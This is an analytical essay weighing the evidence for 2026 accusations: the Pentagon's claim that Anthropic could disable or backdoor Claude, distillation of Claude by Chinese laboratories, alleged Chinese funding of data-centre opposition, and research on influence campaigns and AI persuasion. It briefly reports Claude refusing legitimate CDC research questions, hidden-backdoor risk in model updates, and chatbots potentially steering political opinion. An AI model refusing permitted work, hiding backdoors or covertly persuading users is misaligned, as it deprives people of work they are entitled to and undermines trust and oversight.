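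That phrase would fit Anthropic's 24,000 accounts. Kratsios may have had separate intelligence, or he may have been repeating what the companies had told the government. In the second case, the memo gave their claim more authority without adding evidence.

The claim is hard to check from outside Anthropic. Its figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so most of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually. The case depends on showing that the same people controlled thousands of them, and only Anthropic has the payment details, login records and prompts that could show it.

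A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai replied that the US had turned a technical dispute into "a new round of technology controls" because it was uneasy about China's progress, especially its open-source models. This is a criticism of the motive, and it could be correct even if all 24,000 accounts existed. Anthropic does have a commercial reason to fear downloadable models, but it would have that reason whether or not anyone was copying Claude.

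An outsider could compare the Chinese and American models' answers and look for shared quirks. But the web is now full of text that chatbots wrote, so a model can pick up another model's habits even if its developer never queried that model. Account records would be better evidence, and Anthropic could show them to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would learn who had asked the questions, but would still need the Chinese companies' training data to find out what they had done with the answers. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of their progress came from copying rather than their own research, which is the question that matters most for policy.

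Officials acted quickly anyway. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Kratsios promised that the administration would share information with American developers and coordinate their defences. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for covert copying that amounts to theft, as Axios reported.

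Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. A government that wanted a quiet summit would have waited, and one that wanted leverage would have published when it did, so the timing is weak evidence of motive.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government also called an American company a danger. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

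On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. The claim that the company is a supply-chain risk is hard to reconcile with the claim that its product is essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the designation on X.

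Emil Michael, an under secretary, then made the technical claim in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". If he was right, soldiers who depended on Claude could die. The Pentagon's regulations require its intelligence under secretary to make such an assessment, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering, and he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

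In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the government's record that described, even in general terms, how Anthropic could reach a deployed model. For evidence, Michael had relied on the company's contract terms, its criticism of the Pentagon in the press, and an occasion when an Anthropic executive "questioned" a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation.

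People still disagree about what that executive said. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the incident with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and says Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the executive asserted that an operation would break Claude's terms of use. Lin noted that the record didn't show what the executive's concern was, that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he didn't object to the operation.

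Anthropic answered the technical claim with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business. He says Anthropic's role ends when it hands over a model, after which it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. He also says a deployed model can't change on its own, so Anthropic has to train a replacement to change anything, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test that replacement before anyone uses it.

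Ramasamy works for Anthropic and would be expected to say this. But the government has access to the systems he described and did not contradict him. Its lawyers even relied on his account of the testing in their own argument.

The government then changed its account within a week. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, on 24 March, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

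The claim about future versions is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic decides how to train Claude, and tests might miss a carefully hidden flaw. But Lin observed that many defence suppliers could secretly add something unwanted to an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own product. She also pointed out that Michael had emailed the company on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and she threw out the designation.

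### Why the appeals court disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Lin's case concerned only one of them. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both courts could be right. The law that Lin applied covers sabotage by an "adversary". The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority decided that such manipulation didn't require bad intentions.

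The appeals judges didn't revive the claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government had abandoned it. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could influence the Pentagon's systems through new versions. The Pentagon could in theory keep an old version for ever, but the judges, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, replied that it can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

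They also cited cases in which Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at another agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an episode Lin had also covered. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model can refuse legitimate work, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic planned the refusals.

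The majority's ruling is also weaker evidence about the size of the risk than the headlines suggested. According to Steptoe, the judges had only to decide whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was involved. The decision could meet that standard even if the risk was small.

The best argument for the Pentagon doesn't depend on the technical claim. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that the Pentagon faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander has good reason to want a tool whose maker won't argue about the mission. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by buying from someone else. Lin said it was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help.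 The Pentagon needed to show a security risk in order to bar other companies from using Claude in their defence work.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, worried that the ruling would force the next supplier to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise suggests that officials could now use the law against American companies whose restrictions they dislike.

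For the moment one designation is in force, and Lin's injunction blocks the other. Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers by June, MeriTalk reports. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and in November the government urged the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

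### What outsiders could check

The claims differ greatly in how far anyone outside the government or company concerned could repeat the test.

| Claim | What an outsider would need | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| H20 chips contain a backdoor | Some chips and a skilled laboratory | Unproven; the CAC cited no test |
| DeepSeek's models are easy to hijack and misuse | The downloadable models and computing power | Probably true, though the size of the gap is uncertain |
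| Chinese laboratories copied American models | Both sides' private records | Plausible; the benefit to the Chinese models is unknown |
| Anthropic could disable or alter a deployed Claude | Access to classified systems | Abandoned by the government |
| Anthropic could tamper with a future Claude | Advance knowledge of the new version and its training | Possible, but equally possible for other developers |

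Secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding evidence in the H20 case. The CAC relied on public remarks by Americans, and if it had found a backdoor by testing chips, it could have said what the backdoor did without revealing how its engineers found it. American developers have a better reason to keep their account records private, because the records contain customers' data and would show copiers how to avoid detection. That is a reason to have an auditor check the records, but so far the public has had to rely on the companies' own statements.

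The Pentagon's claim was the hardest for the public to test, but it was examined the most thoroughly because Anthropic could sue. Michael had to put his reasons in writing, Anthropic's engineers could answer them, and a judge could compare what he declared on 17 March with what he declared a week later. The government could have supported the claim without publishing anything, since judges can read classified evidence in private, but it dropped the claim instead. Nvidia and DeepSeek have had no comparable chance to make their accusers produce evidence.

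## What would prove that a campaign is directed or paid for

The five accusations differ in how much they depend on a hidden backer. Amodei signs his own warnings, and the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia under its own name, so nobody has to prove who was behind either. Accusations against industry groups, donors and foreign states usually also claim that someone else paid the speaker or told the speaker what to say. Accusers tend to support this claim with whatever connection they can find, but some connections are much stronger evidence than others.

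### A ladder of evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Record that could establish it | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|
| Similar messages | Published articles and posts | Anyone |
| Shared audiences | Data on who follows, reads and reposts | Platforms; researchers in part |
| Past association | Job histories, board lists, event programmes | Mostly anyone |
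| Money received | Tax filings, grant lists, bank records | The public in part; tax authorities and courts |
| Money received for this purpose | Grant agreements, contracts, invoices | Payer and recipient; investigators with a subpoena |
| Instructions | Messages, work orders, testimony from someone involved | The people involved; investigators with a subpoena; sometimes a platform |

Similar messages are weak evidence of direction because independent people often say the same thing. Suppose 95% of groups working for a foreign state would complain about data centres and electricity bills, and 80% of independent opponents would too. Hearing a group make this complaint then multiplies the odds that it works for a foreign state by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. An unusual mistake that appears in both a state's material and a group's leaflet would be much stronger evidence, since two people are unlikely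 to make it independently.

Shared audiences and old friendships are also weak evidence that a campaign is directed or paid for, because people who agree tend to follow, hire and marry one another. Most of the links The Stanford Review describes between effective altruists are of this kind.

Money is better evidence, but US tax filings show only part of it. Charities publish their returns but can remove most donors' names from the public copy. A donor can also give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at another charity, and the recipient may then see only that charity's name. *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas*, an Epoch Times article (Zhang, 2026), quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, describing a chain of companies and funds in which the donor's name "has been stripped away three or four times".

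A grant for general expenses doesn't show that the donor wanted a particular campaign, so an investigator also needs evidence of what the money was for. Showing that someone directed the campaign takes separate evidence of instructions, because a volunteer can follow orders without pay and a well-funded group can ignore its donor.

### The case that China funds the opposition

The most influential version of this claim comes from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns mainly for the cryptocurrency industry. Its report *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (May 2026) describes three sources of foreign influence on the opposition to data centres. Sam Lyman, who wrote it, used to work for Riot Platforms, a company with an AI infrastructure business, as his biography on the report's page discloses.

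Lyman first points to state media. China's international broadcaster blamed data centres for a "major spike in energy prices" in parts of the US, and Russia's RT promoted campaigns to ban them in four states. Meanwhile, China was paying up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres, so it evidently doesn't object to data centres as such.

The report is strongest on Neville Roy Singham, an American software entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai. He sent about $278 million to six US non-profits between 2017 and 2023. The New York Times found in 2023 that groups in his network shared staff and offices, reposted one another's articles hundreds of times, and interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing their ties. Singham's wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded the anti-war group CodePink, which got about a quarter of its budget from the network. In January 2026 CodePink criticised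 two of Meta's data centres by name and linked them to a "new Cold War on China".

The third source is European philanthropy. The Wyss Foundation, set up by a Swiss billionaire, gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025, Americans for Financial Reform joined more than 230 organisations in demanding a national freeze on new data centres. Then, 107 days later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for such a freeze.

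Lyman's strongest argument is for disclosure. A man with ties to Chinese propaganda organisations funds American groups that take Beijing's side on chip exports and campaign against particular American data centres. Residents could reasonably want to know that even if nobody in Beijing gave an order. Lyman also accepts that many local concerns are legitimate and leaves it to investigators to determine whether the three sources "formally coordinate".

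### How far the evidence goes

The state media coverage proves what Beijing and Moscow publish, but not that they pay Americans to agree. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* points out that American outlets had published many stories on the same subjects.

The European money has no visible connection with China. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley went through the report's links one by one. He disagrees with the environmental groups about data centres, so he isn't defending his own side. He found that the Oak Foundation, a Swiss-based donor, gave $1 million in 2018 towards making China's overseas building programme less polluting. Lyman calls such grants "direct policy and financial ties" to China, but Oak was paying for work on Chinese projects, not receiving money from China.

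The sums also look smaller on inspection. Lyman writes that foreign-linked charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy and that a "significant portion" now goes to groups driving the campaign. The only total he gives for groups opposing data centres is $39 million across 12 organisations, which is about 2% of $2 billion. Other opponents may have received additional money. But Masley notes that the $39 million paid for all kinds of work, mostly over ten years or longer, so much of the funding came before the dispute began.

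Masley also checked the 231 groups that signed the December letter and found two with loose ties to Singham's network. It would be odd for Beijing to order the resulting bill, which would ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards. Masley takes those countries to include China. Tricontinental, a think tank that Singham funds, had also argued against American chip controls for nearly five years.

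In April, Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat, and two of its four speakers were Chinese academics. Lyman calls the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign" but gives no evidence of how Sanders chose the two academics. Both are well known outside China for their work on AI governance, so Sanders had an ordinary reason to invite them. His office's emails would show whether he had another.

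Singham's support for the non-profits is much better established. One of them, The People's Forum, publicly called him "a Marxist comrade" who had donated most of his wealth. But the payments in question run only to 2023, and Masley dates the network's articles specifically about data centres to mid-2025 or later. About $235 million of the $278 million went to two funds, and Lyman's first report gives no example of either campaigning against data centres, though they may have passed money to groups that did. Later payments may also be missing, since a charity can file its 2025 return as late as November 2026.

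Lyman nevertheless wrote on Garry's List, a political website, that the $278 million had gone to "nonprofits that have been campaigning against data centers". That is true of some recipients, but a reader could easily think Singham gave the money for that purpose.

Proving that China funds these groups would also require evidence that China paid Singham. He reportedly sold his software company for $785 million in 2017, the year the donations began, so he could have afforded them himself. Lyman's evidence is a 2024 document in which Delhi police charged that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of a network that included an Indian news site. Lyman's conclusion says the payments were "judicially identified" as Chinese, but the document is a police accusation, not a court finding.

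The Bitcoin Policy Institute dropped other qualifications when it turned the report into an interactive website, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*. Lyman had written that same-day publication by two related outlets is "often" the signature of a coordinated operation, and that a gap as short as 107 days "typically" distinguishes organised advocacy from spontaneous opposition. The website omits both words.

NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that, in a Washington Post article, several of the groups denied any Chinese funding or involvement. These denials are weak evidence, because a group secretly taking Chinese money would deny it too.

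Independent researchers have found little evidence that the online opposition is directed or paid for. Dina Sadek of Graphika told WIRED that Americans were leading it and that her company had "not yet seen evidence" of organised foreign operations, with two exceptions. These were a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages like those that Alethea traced to Bangladesh. But Graphika studies posts and can't see bank transfers. Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out quiet Chinese payments to influencers or others, though he saw no need for them when so many real people were already angry.

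### A socialist party in 14 states

Lyman's second report, published in June, covers 21 local campaigns involving the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party that shares some leaders with Singham's non-profits. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, the campaigns led to ten temporary freezes, one permanent ban and four rejected or withdrawn projects, and held up about $23.6 billion of investment.

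The party mattered in Prince George's County, Maryland. It gathered more than 20,000 signatures against a $5 billion project, and the local NPR station described the party as leading the fight. The county paused permits and later approved a two-year freeze.

The institute's role is less clear elsewhere. Projects in DeForest, Wisconsin, and Franklin Township, Indiana, make up $13 billion of the $23.6 billion, or 55%. The institute says on its website that a residents' group led the Indiana campaign, and Masley says the same of DeForest. Another $3.6 billion comes from a Tucson project that moved to land outside the city and is going ahead.

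Masley argues that Lyman doesn't show Singham funding the party. The party's founders split from another Marxist party in 2004, long before Singham built his network. Lyman relies partly on James Chambers, a wealthy activist who used to organise with Singham and has since fallen out with his circle. Chambers says the party controls two of Singham's non-profits. A former insider's testimony can be very good evidence, but Chambers describes the party using Singham's organisations, which doesn't show that Singham runs the party.

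A long chain of connections can look stronger than it is. For China to be paying for the party's data-centre campaigns through Singham, China must give money to Singham, Singham must fund the party, and the party must spend that money on those campaigns. If each of these were 70% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three were true would be only 34% (0.7³).

### Kevin O'Leary's "two cells"

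O'Leary made the strongest accusation on 11 May 2026, when he told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that data scientists he had hired had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. According to the complaint in *Alliance for a Better Utah v. OLeary* (2026), he meant Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning non-profit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy. The Alliance replied with a statement headed *The only foreign interest in this data center is Kevin from Canada*.

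His evidence was supposed to include IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Fortune (2026) reports that he complained of a flood of comments he thought bots had written, and Masley says he traced posts on Instagram and X to the two groups. But those platforms don't show users the IP addresses of commenters, so his team would have needed data that the platforms normally keep private. Even with that data, comments from connections in Utah would mostly suggest that people in Utah had written them.

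He also cited tax filings, which outsiders can check. The Alliance's communications director told NPR that O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars coming from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR found that the group's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. The 2024 filing doesn't rule out a small foreign gift or a payment in 2026, but the revenue it reports is too small to include millions of dollars.

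On 25 June O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded the people and groups he had named. Bartiromo apologised the next day. The Coffman Chronicle's *Kevin O’Leary and Fox News Sued Over China Claims* reports that she corrected the funding claim and also said Fox knew of no evidence that the people and groups had acted at the direction of Chinese interests.

The two groups and their founders sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation on 15 July, accusing them of a "weekslong smear campaign", according to KPCW's *Utahns sue O’Leary, Fox News over ‘smear campaign’* (2026). In September both defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. O'Leary's lawyers called his remarks hyperbole and argued that "no reasonable viewer would take them as factual reports", as quoted in KSL's *Kevin O'Leary, Fox News seek dismissal of defamation lawsuit*. That argument is hard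 to reconcile with his claim that the evidence was "irrefutable". At least one politician, Utah state senator Todd Weiler, seems to have believed him. Weiler apologised for sharing the claim, and a headline listed beside Banta's (2026) article, *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*, quotes the apology as "I was duped".

A third person O'Leary had named, Taylor Knuth, filed his own suit on 14 October. KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims* reports that Knuth had left the Alliance a month before the interview and that he says his job leads dried up afterwards. The article mentions no ruling on the first case. If the judge lets that case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand whatever O'Leary's data scientists produced. If the judge dismisses it because O'Leary was only giving an opinion, that wouldn't show that what he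 said was true.

### Letters to the Justice Department

The theory reached Congress before O'Leary's retraction. On 4 June Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote of "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" and asked for a briefing within two weeks. Masley says they relied mainly on Lyman's first report and on another group's report about European donors.

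Six days later the Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party". He repeated the $2 billion figure without saying that it came from European-linked charities. He also wrote that "various investigations have found" that the Chinese government ultimately funds Singham's network. He may have meant other investigations, but the only support for this claim in Lyman's report, which he cites, is the charge by the Delhi police. On 21 July Gooden (2026), a letter from the House to the Justice Department, cited Lyman's report again, along with OpenAI's findings.

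None of these letters seems to have led to a public finding about data centres. The investigations that have moved forward are about Singham's finances. In June, *DOJ launches grand jury probe into Marxist mogul Neville Roy Singham's funding* (Nomani, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that a grand jury in Manhattan was examining alleged financial crimes. *Communist Elite Neville Roy Singham Investigated for Foreign Agent and Tax Violations* (Vazquez, 2026), a post on a partisan website, says that investigators are also looking at whether Singham broke the law on foreign agents. Neither report mentions charges, and a conviction for a financial crime wouldn't by itself show that China paid for protests.

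The House Ways and Means Committee is asking for the most useful records. In July it subpoenaed The People's Forum, Tricontinental and the media outlet BreakThrough News for documents about their finances and communications with Singham about control of the organisations. In October it threatened to question 21 people under oath. The Tribune's *Neville Roy Singham linked non-profits reject US Congress diktat* reports that The People's Forum and BreakThrough News refused to comply. BreakThrough News says it receives no outside editorial direction and that questioning its journalists would violate press freedom. A group might refuse because it has something to hide or simply because it objects to politicians reading its journalists' messages.

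Cotton and Lyman both note that prosecutors haven't charged anyone in the network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who act for foreign interests in American politics to register. The absence of charges proves little, because prosecutors could decline a case even if the evidence was good. *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (Bowman and Ginsburg, 2026) explains that in February 2025 the Justice Department sharply limited criminal enforcement to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

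### Why good data may still not name the client

Investigators with excellent records can still fail to identify who ordered a campaign. OpenAI, for example, had the prompts of the "Tech and Tariffs" users but couldn't establish exactly who they worked for. A platform's logs may show what language someone writes in, when they work and which accounts share a device, but a police employee, a contractor and a contractor's freelancer could leave almost identical logs.

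To prove that a campaign was directed or paid for, investigators would need a contract, a payment record or a witness, and those are usually in the country that ran the campaign. If the work was subcontracted, each subcontractor may know only who hired them. A leaked invoice might therefore identify a Chinese provincial office without showing whether anyone in Beijing had approved the work.

News reports often skip these distinctions. OpenAI had linked its other case to a private company with provincial clients, but *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) called the operators "China-backed operatives". *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, said Lyman's report revealed foreign actors "coordinating efforts behind the scenes", but Lyman had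 left that for investigators to decide.

### Hidden backing as an argument

An accusation of foreign backing is politically useful even without proof. Richards observes that dissent becomes easier to dismiss once somebody has tied it to foreign influence. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, told an industry audience that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to NPR. An official who says this can avoid discussing whether a data centre will raise a town's bills, which doesn't depend on who funded the opposition.

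The accused also have trouble clearing themselves. If they publish their financial accounts, an accuser can reply that the money went through someone else, which leaves the accused in the same position as Nvidia with its chips. An accuser who treats missing records as proof of concealment makes the claim impossible to disprove.

But some people do hide their role, and their critics are sometimes right before they can prove it. Build American AI, for instance, admitted its vendor's role in anonymous accounts only after Johnston and Lorenz had exposed the accounts. A secret sponsor would also try to keep its name out of tax filings, so the absence of a suspected sponsor's name is only modest evidence that it wasn't involved.

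Accusers can be fair to both possibilities by claiming only what their records show. They can accurately say that CodePink got about a quarter of its budget from a network funded by an American in Shanghai with ties to Chinese propaganda organisations. They would need a record of payment to say that China pays for the protests.

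## Whether amplification changes minds

A campaign can have a proven sponsor and still change no one's mind. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum as saying that "some of this propaganda is being effective" in building opposition to data centres. To know that, Burgum would need evidence of what people believed before and after they saw the propaganda. Public reports mostly count posts and accounts, and readers can easily mistake those counts for evidence of influence.

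### Four things to measure

| Quantity | What you need to measure it | What people often use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Posts made | A full list of the campaign's accounts and posts | The number of accounts a platform suspended |
| People reached | The platform's records of views by real users | Likes, or follower counts |
| Beliefs changed | The same people's opinions before and after, and a comparison group that didn't see the posts | Views |
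| Decisions changed | Votes, donations or permits, and an estimate of what would have happened anyway | The result |

Likes are a poor substitute for views, because most people who see a post don't react to it. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) cites Twitter's figures for Russian accounts in 2016, which work out to about 200 views for every like, reply or retweet. At that rate, a post with 50 views would usually get no reaction. But likes can also exaggerate an audience, since operators can have their fake accounts like one another's posts.

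People's beliefs and actions can change independently. A resident may come to dislike data centres but never attend a hearing, while someone who has disliked them for years may attend one only because a post mentioned the date.

### Covert campaigns with small audiences

The six fake networks that Twitter exposed before the 2022 US midterms mostly failed to find an audience. 84% of their tweets got no likes, according to *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022). That figure probably overstates the failure slightly because it includes retweets, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original post. Twitter also removed the networks before they could build a larger following, so the figure doesn't show what the operators could have achieved with more time.

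One of the two most successful networks had 16 accounts, most of which seemed to belong to opponents of Donald Trump, and it joined a community whose members followed one another back. It produced only 3.5% of the tweets but received about 1.36 million likes, or 55 per tweet. Its most retweeted post was a joke about Trump's America as a horror story. People who enjoyed the joke presumably disliked Trump already, so even this large audience isn't evidence that the network changed minds.

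The other network ran a fake progressive group called 10Votes81. The group had only 2,244 followers, but it reached some people who were useful to the operators. A candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, and the organisers of a real voting-rights event included its logo among those of their partners.

To look for changes in belief, Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during 2016 and checked how many posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency had appeared in their feeds. In the last month before the election, the feeds contained an average of four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. That average overstates the typical user's exposure, because 1% of the users, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the total. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts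 in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the operators were mostly reaching people who already favoured Trump.

The researchers then compared each user's opinions before the campaign with their opinions just before the election. They found no sign that people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved further towards Trump's positions. Their best estimate was that the posts had lowered Trump's share of the vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The top of that interval is about as large as Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, so the results don't rule out a small but important effect there.

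Exposure to the Russian posts was not random, so some other difference between users could have hidden an effect. The study also covers only Twitter and leaves out the stolen Democratic emails. Still, the Internet Research Agency had reached Category Six on Nimmo's scale, so an operation can get the highest rating for spread without a measurable effect on votes.

### What a 14-minute conversation can do

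People are easier to persuade once somebody has their attention. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

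Ordinary people recruited online moved the ratings 4.7 points further than the control chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points further, and AI systems moved them about 14. In later experiments, professional canvassers reached 6.9 points, and debaters who had practised against the AI and studied its replies reached 9.7.

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing inaccurate claims, which is a particular problem in disputes about AI risk, where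 few people can check a technical claim.

The AI could change behaviour too. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically 10 months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also did not detect any effect on a new decision about donating to charity, made about four and a half months after the first.

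The experiments also paid people for their attention, an advantage propagandists rarely have. Suppose a campaign wants to move average opinion by one point in a county of 100,000 adults. At 12.9 points per conversation, it would have to talk to about 7,800 of them, which would take roughly 1,800 hours. For the change to last 10 months, it would have to talk to about 53,000, more than half the county's adults. AI makes these conversations cheap to run, but the campaign still has to find people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that the size of an audience may matter more than how persuasive each message is.

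AI developers, however, do have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. A company that wanted to change minds about AI regulation could reach far more people through its chatbot's answers than a contractor could with fake accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't look for evidence of companies doing this, but outsiders could, by asking each company's chatbot the same questions about proposed AI laws and comparing the answers.

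### Could foreign posts explain the opposition to data centres?

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of Americans surveyed from 2 to 18 March 2026 opposed a local data centre. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. Opposition to data centres was also more intense, with 48% strongly opposed, compared with 34% for a nuclear plant (Gallup, 2026).

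Gallup hadn't asked about data centres before its March survey, so its polls can't show when the opposition grew. The Chinese campaign that OpenAI and X exposed was posting in January, early enough to have affected the survey. But people were already angry in 2025, when Abigail Spanberger campaigned on the issue in Virginia and, in December, more than 230 organisations demanded a national freeze.

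The numbers are much harder to reconcile with a foreign cause. The 71% of American adults who are opposed amount to about 174 million people, even using the 2016 population figure that Eady and colleagues cite. The 90 posts that Linvill found had no engagement. At about 200 views per reaction, they probably had no more than 600 views in total. If the posts he couldn't find had a hundred times as many views, they would still have reached at most one opponent in 2,900.

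Foreign state media had larger audiences, but the roughly 700 mentions Alethea counted date from January to June, so many came after the survey.

The opponents' reasons also don't closely match the January campaign, which focused on the price of electricity. In a follow-up survey in April, half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, such as water and energy, while about one in five mentioned economic costs of any kind, including utility bills. If the campaign had created the opposition, bills would probably be the main complaint.

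A national poll can't rule out a local effect, because a few dozen angry residents might change a county board's decision without affecting the poll. The Facebook pages run from Bangladesh may also have had many more readers than the fake accounts on X. But anyone who claims that foreign posts changed a decision should be able to name the decision and show that people involved in it had seen the posts.

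### What the midterms reveal about money

Groups that campaign openly have less trouble reaching people because they can pay to show their message to millions. The 2026 midterms were a large test of such spending, but the results are hard to interpret.

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it ran better ads. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance would expect 42 winners even if its money had no effect.

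A spokesman for the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Losses don't prove that the money was wasted, either. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results by 4 November. Most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency groups, including more than $64 million spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

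The AI groups' most surprising defeat was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points. White puts the AI groups' spending for her at nearly $4.1 million, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) say in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that one group alone spent $4.8 million. She might have lost by more without that spending.

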